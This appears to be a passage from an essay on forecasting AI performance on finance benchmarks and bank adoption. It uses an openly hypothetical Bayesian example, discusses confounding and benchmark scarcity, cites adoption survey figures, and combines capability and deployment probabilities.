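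Suppose her list has 30 releases, and a pass on the finance test followed 10 of them. A scientific result came before 8 of those 10 and before 12 of the other 20, so its likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.6. If a jump on office tasks came before 7 of the 10 and 4 of the 20, its likelihoods are 0.7 and 0.2.

With only thirty releases, the theorem's ratio of 1.33 would have a 95 per cent uncertainty range of about 0.8 to 2.1, so the data could not show that success on theorems raises the chance of passing. The range for office tasks would be about 1.3 to 9.2, which is wide but entirely above 1. Both ranges are too narrow, since several releases may come from one developer and share most of their training.

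Newer models do better at both theorems and finance, so results on the two can be correlated just because of release dates. The forecaster should compare models released within the same few months, or first predict the finance score from the release date and then check whether scientific results predict the difference between the actual and predicted scores. She should also repeat this with more than one finance test, because a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

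Nobody appears to have published such a list for finance, and the main finance benchmarks are too new to provide many cases. For now, a forecaster could count ten-point gains instead of waiting for models to pass a high threshold. That would give more cases, but a ten-point gain from a low starting score may matter little to a bank.

### When banks would use it

Even if a model passes half of a set of banking tasks, banks may not use it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent of British financial firms said they used some form of AI, but only 2 per cent of their uses let AI make decisions entirely on its own. Both figures are two years old and have probably risen, but using AI is a much lower standard than letting it do the work.

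Firms can also adopt AI before it is competent. A bank may give every analyst an AI assistant that drafts emails and finds figures in filings but can't complete a buyout model. Adoption rates, high or low, are therefore poor evidence of whether AI can do the whole job.

Christiano expected the delay between capability and use to shrink as AI improved, since people should have to adjust less to more capable systems. Yudkowsky thought most of the delay came from regulation and bureaucracy, which better technology doesn't remove. Both effects are likely in finance. A better agent may learn a bank's spreadsheet conventions in an hour, but the bank still has to decide who is responsible if the agent misprices a loan.

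A forecast about jobs or spending therefore needs a second probability. If the chance that models will pass the banking test is 60 per cent, and the chance that a typical bank will then let them work without a full human check within a year is 20 per cent, the chance of both is 12 per cent. I made up the 20 per cent, like the numbers in the Bayesian example. It should hardly change when a model proves a theorem, but it could change very quickly if regulators decided who is liable for an agent's mistakes.
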